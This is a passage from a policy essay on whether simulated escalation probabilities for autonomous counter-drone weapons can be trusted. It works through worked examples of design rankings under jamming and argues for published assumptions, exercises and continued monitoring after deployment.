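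Supporters of simulated probabilities can point out that governments will make fielding decisions with or without them. In September 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons telling commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. Commanders can't weigh two risks without some idea of their size, and if nobody estimates the risk of a spiral, it is easiest to assume that the risk is zero.

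A simulation can also be useful when its probabilities are wrong. If importance sampling finds that a certain firing mode combined with a slow supervisor leads to 50 engagements, engineers can test that combination on the real equipment. When the analyst compares two versions of A's policy against the same opponents, many of the simulator's errors affect both. In the return-fire model, cutting A's mean number of replies makes a spiral less likely whatever B's mean is, even though the probability varies by a factor of 65 million across the three opponents.

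Leys considers the complaint that, without historical data, analysts of autonomous weapons risk "mistaking projections for data". He answers that evidence-based prediction has long been part of US defence planning, and that making educated guesses now is much less risky than waiting until military autonomy has matured.

Critics can reply that most predictions used in planning can eventually be checked against events, whereas this one may not be checkable for decades. Suppose a developer claims that the probability of a spiral is 7.3 in 10 million per encounter, and the true figure is ten times higher. With 10,000 encounters a year, the chance of a decade without a spiral would be 48%, compared with 93% if the claim were correct. Ten years without a spiral would therefore be only weak evidence about which figure is right, and by then both sides would have replaced their software several times.

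People can also drop the conditions attached to an estimate as they pass it through an organisation. An analyst may write "7.3 in 10 million, for this opponent, without jamming", while the official who approves the weapon sees only "less than one in a million". The counter-drone memo could make this more likely, because it requires officials to reuse test results from other services and to grant interim approval when tests point to "low or manageable" risk. Reusing results makes sense for a radio's range or a gun's accuracy, which stay much the same from one service to another, but the probability of a spiral depends on the opponent.

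There are few people who might catch such a mistake. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Pentagon division that helps teach the department's responsible-AI guidelines was authorised to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

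A low simulated probability of escalation may mean only that the analyst left something out, so it shouldn't be enough to justify fielding a weapon. A high one is more useful, because engineers can examine the runs that produced it and decide whether those events could really happen. If so, that is a good reason to delay fielding the weapon, even if the exact figure is wrong.

### Making the figures harder to misuse

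Ranking designs doesn't require an exact probability, but the ranking can depend on the scenario distribution. An example is comparing a simulation in which both forces use design X with one in which both use design Y.

| | Design X | Design Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean replies in normal encounters | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Mean replies under jamming | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Spirals per million encounters, no jamming | 0.0013 | 0.73 |
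| Spirals per million encounters, jamming in 1 of 1,000 | 43 | 11 |

Without jamming, X looks more than 500 times safer than Y, but with jamming in one encounter out of 1,000, X is four times as dangerous as Y. The ranking reverses when jamming affects about one encounter in 45,000, a frequency that nobody is likely to know in advance. A ranking is therefore convincing only if it stays the same across all plausible scenario distributions and opponents. When it doesn't, the analyst should report where it changes, so that officials can see what the choice depends on.

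Publishing the assumptions behind an estimate makes it harder to quote the estimate without them. The developer would state the threshold, the horizon, the scenario distribution and the set of opponents, and replace "7.3 in 10 million, plus or minus 10%" with "between one in 760 million and one in 17,000, if the mean number of replies is between 0.4 and 0.6". Secrecy is an obstacle. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies its autonomous weapons directive to specific weapons. An enemy could also exploit some of the details, such as the size of a cap on automatic fire. Independent reviewers with security clearances could check the full assumptions, but the public would have to trust the reviewers.

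Exercises can provide some of the missing data. CSIS recommends including autonomous systems in training from the start and systematically analyzing, after each mission, how they behaved and where they failed. At two engagements per exchange, about 95 exchanges would supply the 190 engagements needed to measure a mean of 0.5 to within 0.1. That is enough to expose a badly inaccurate simulator. But exercises use a stand-in for the real opponent, and there is about a one-in-four chance that none of the 95 exchanges would reach ten engagements.

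The organisers could get around this by starting some exercises in the middle of a chain, as splitting does. They could switch off several radars, cut a communications link, tell both sides that nine engagements have already taken place, and count the replies from there. If the mean had risen from 0.5 to 0.9 by that stage, 190 engagements would be more than enough to detect the increase.

Monitoring has to continue once the weapon is in service, since either side's software may change. The directive requires it, but in the review that KJZZ describes, officials on three of ten Pentagon AI projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.
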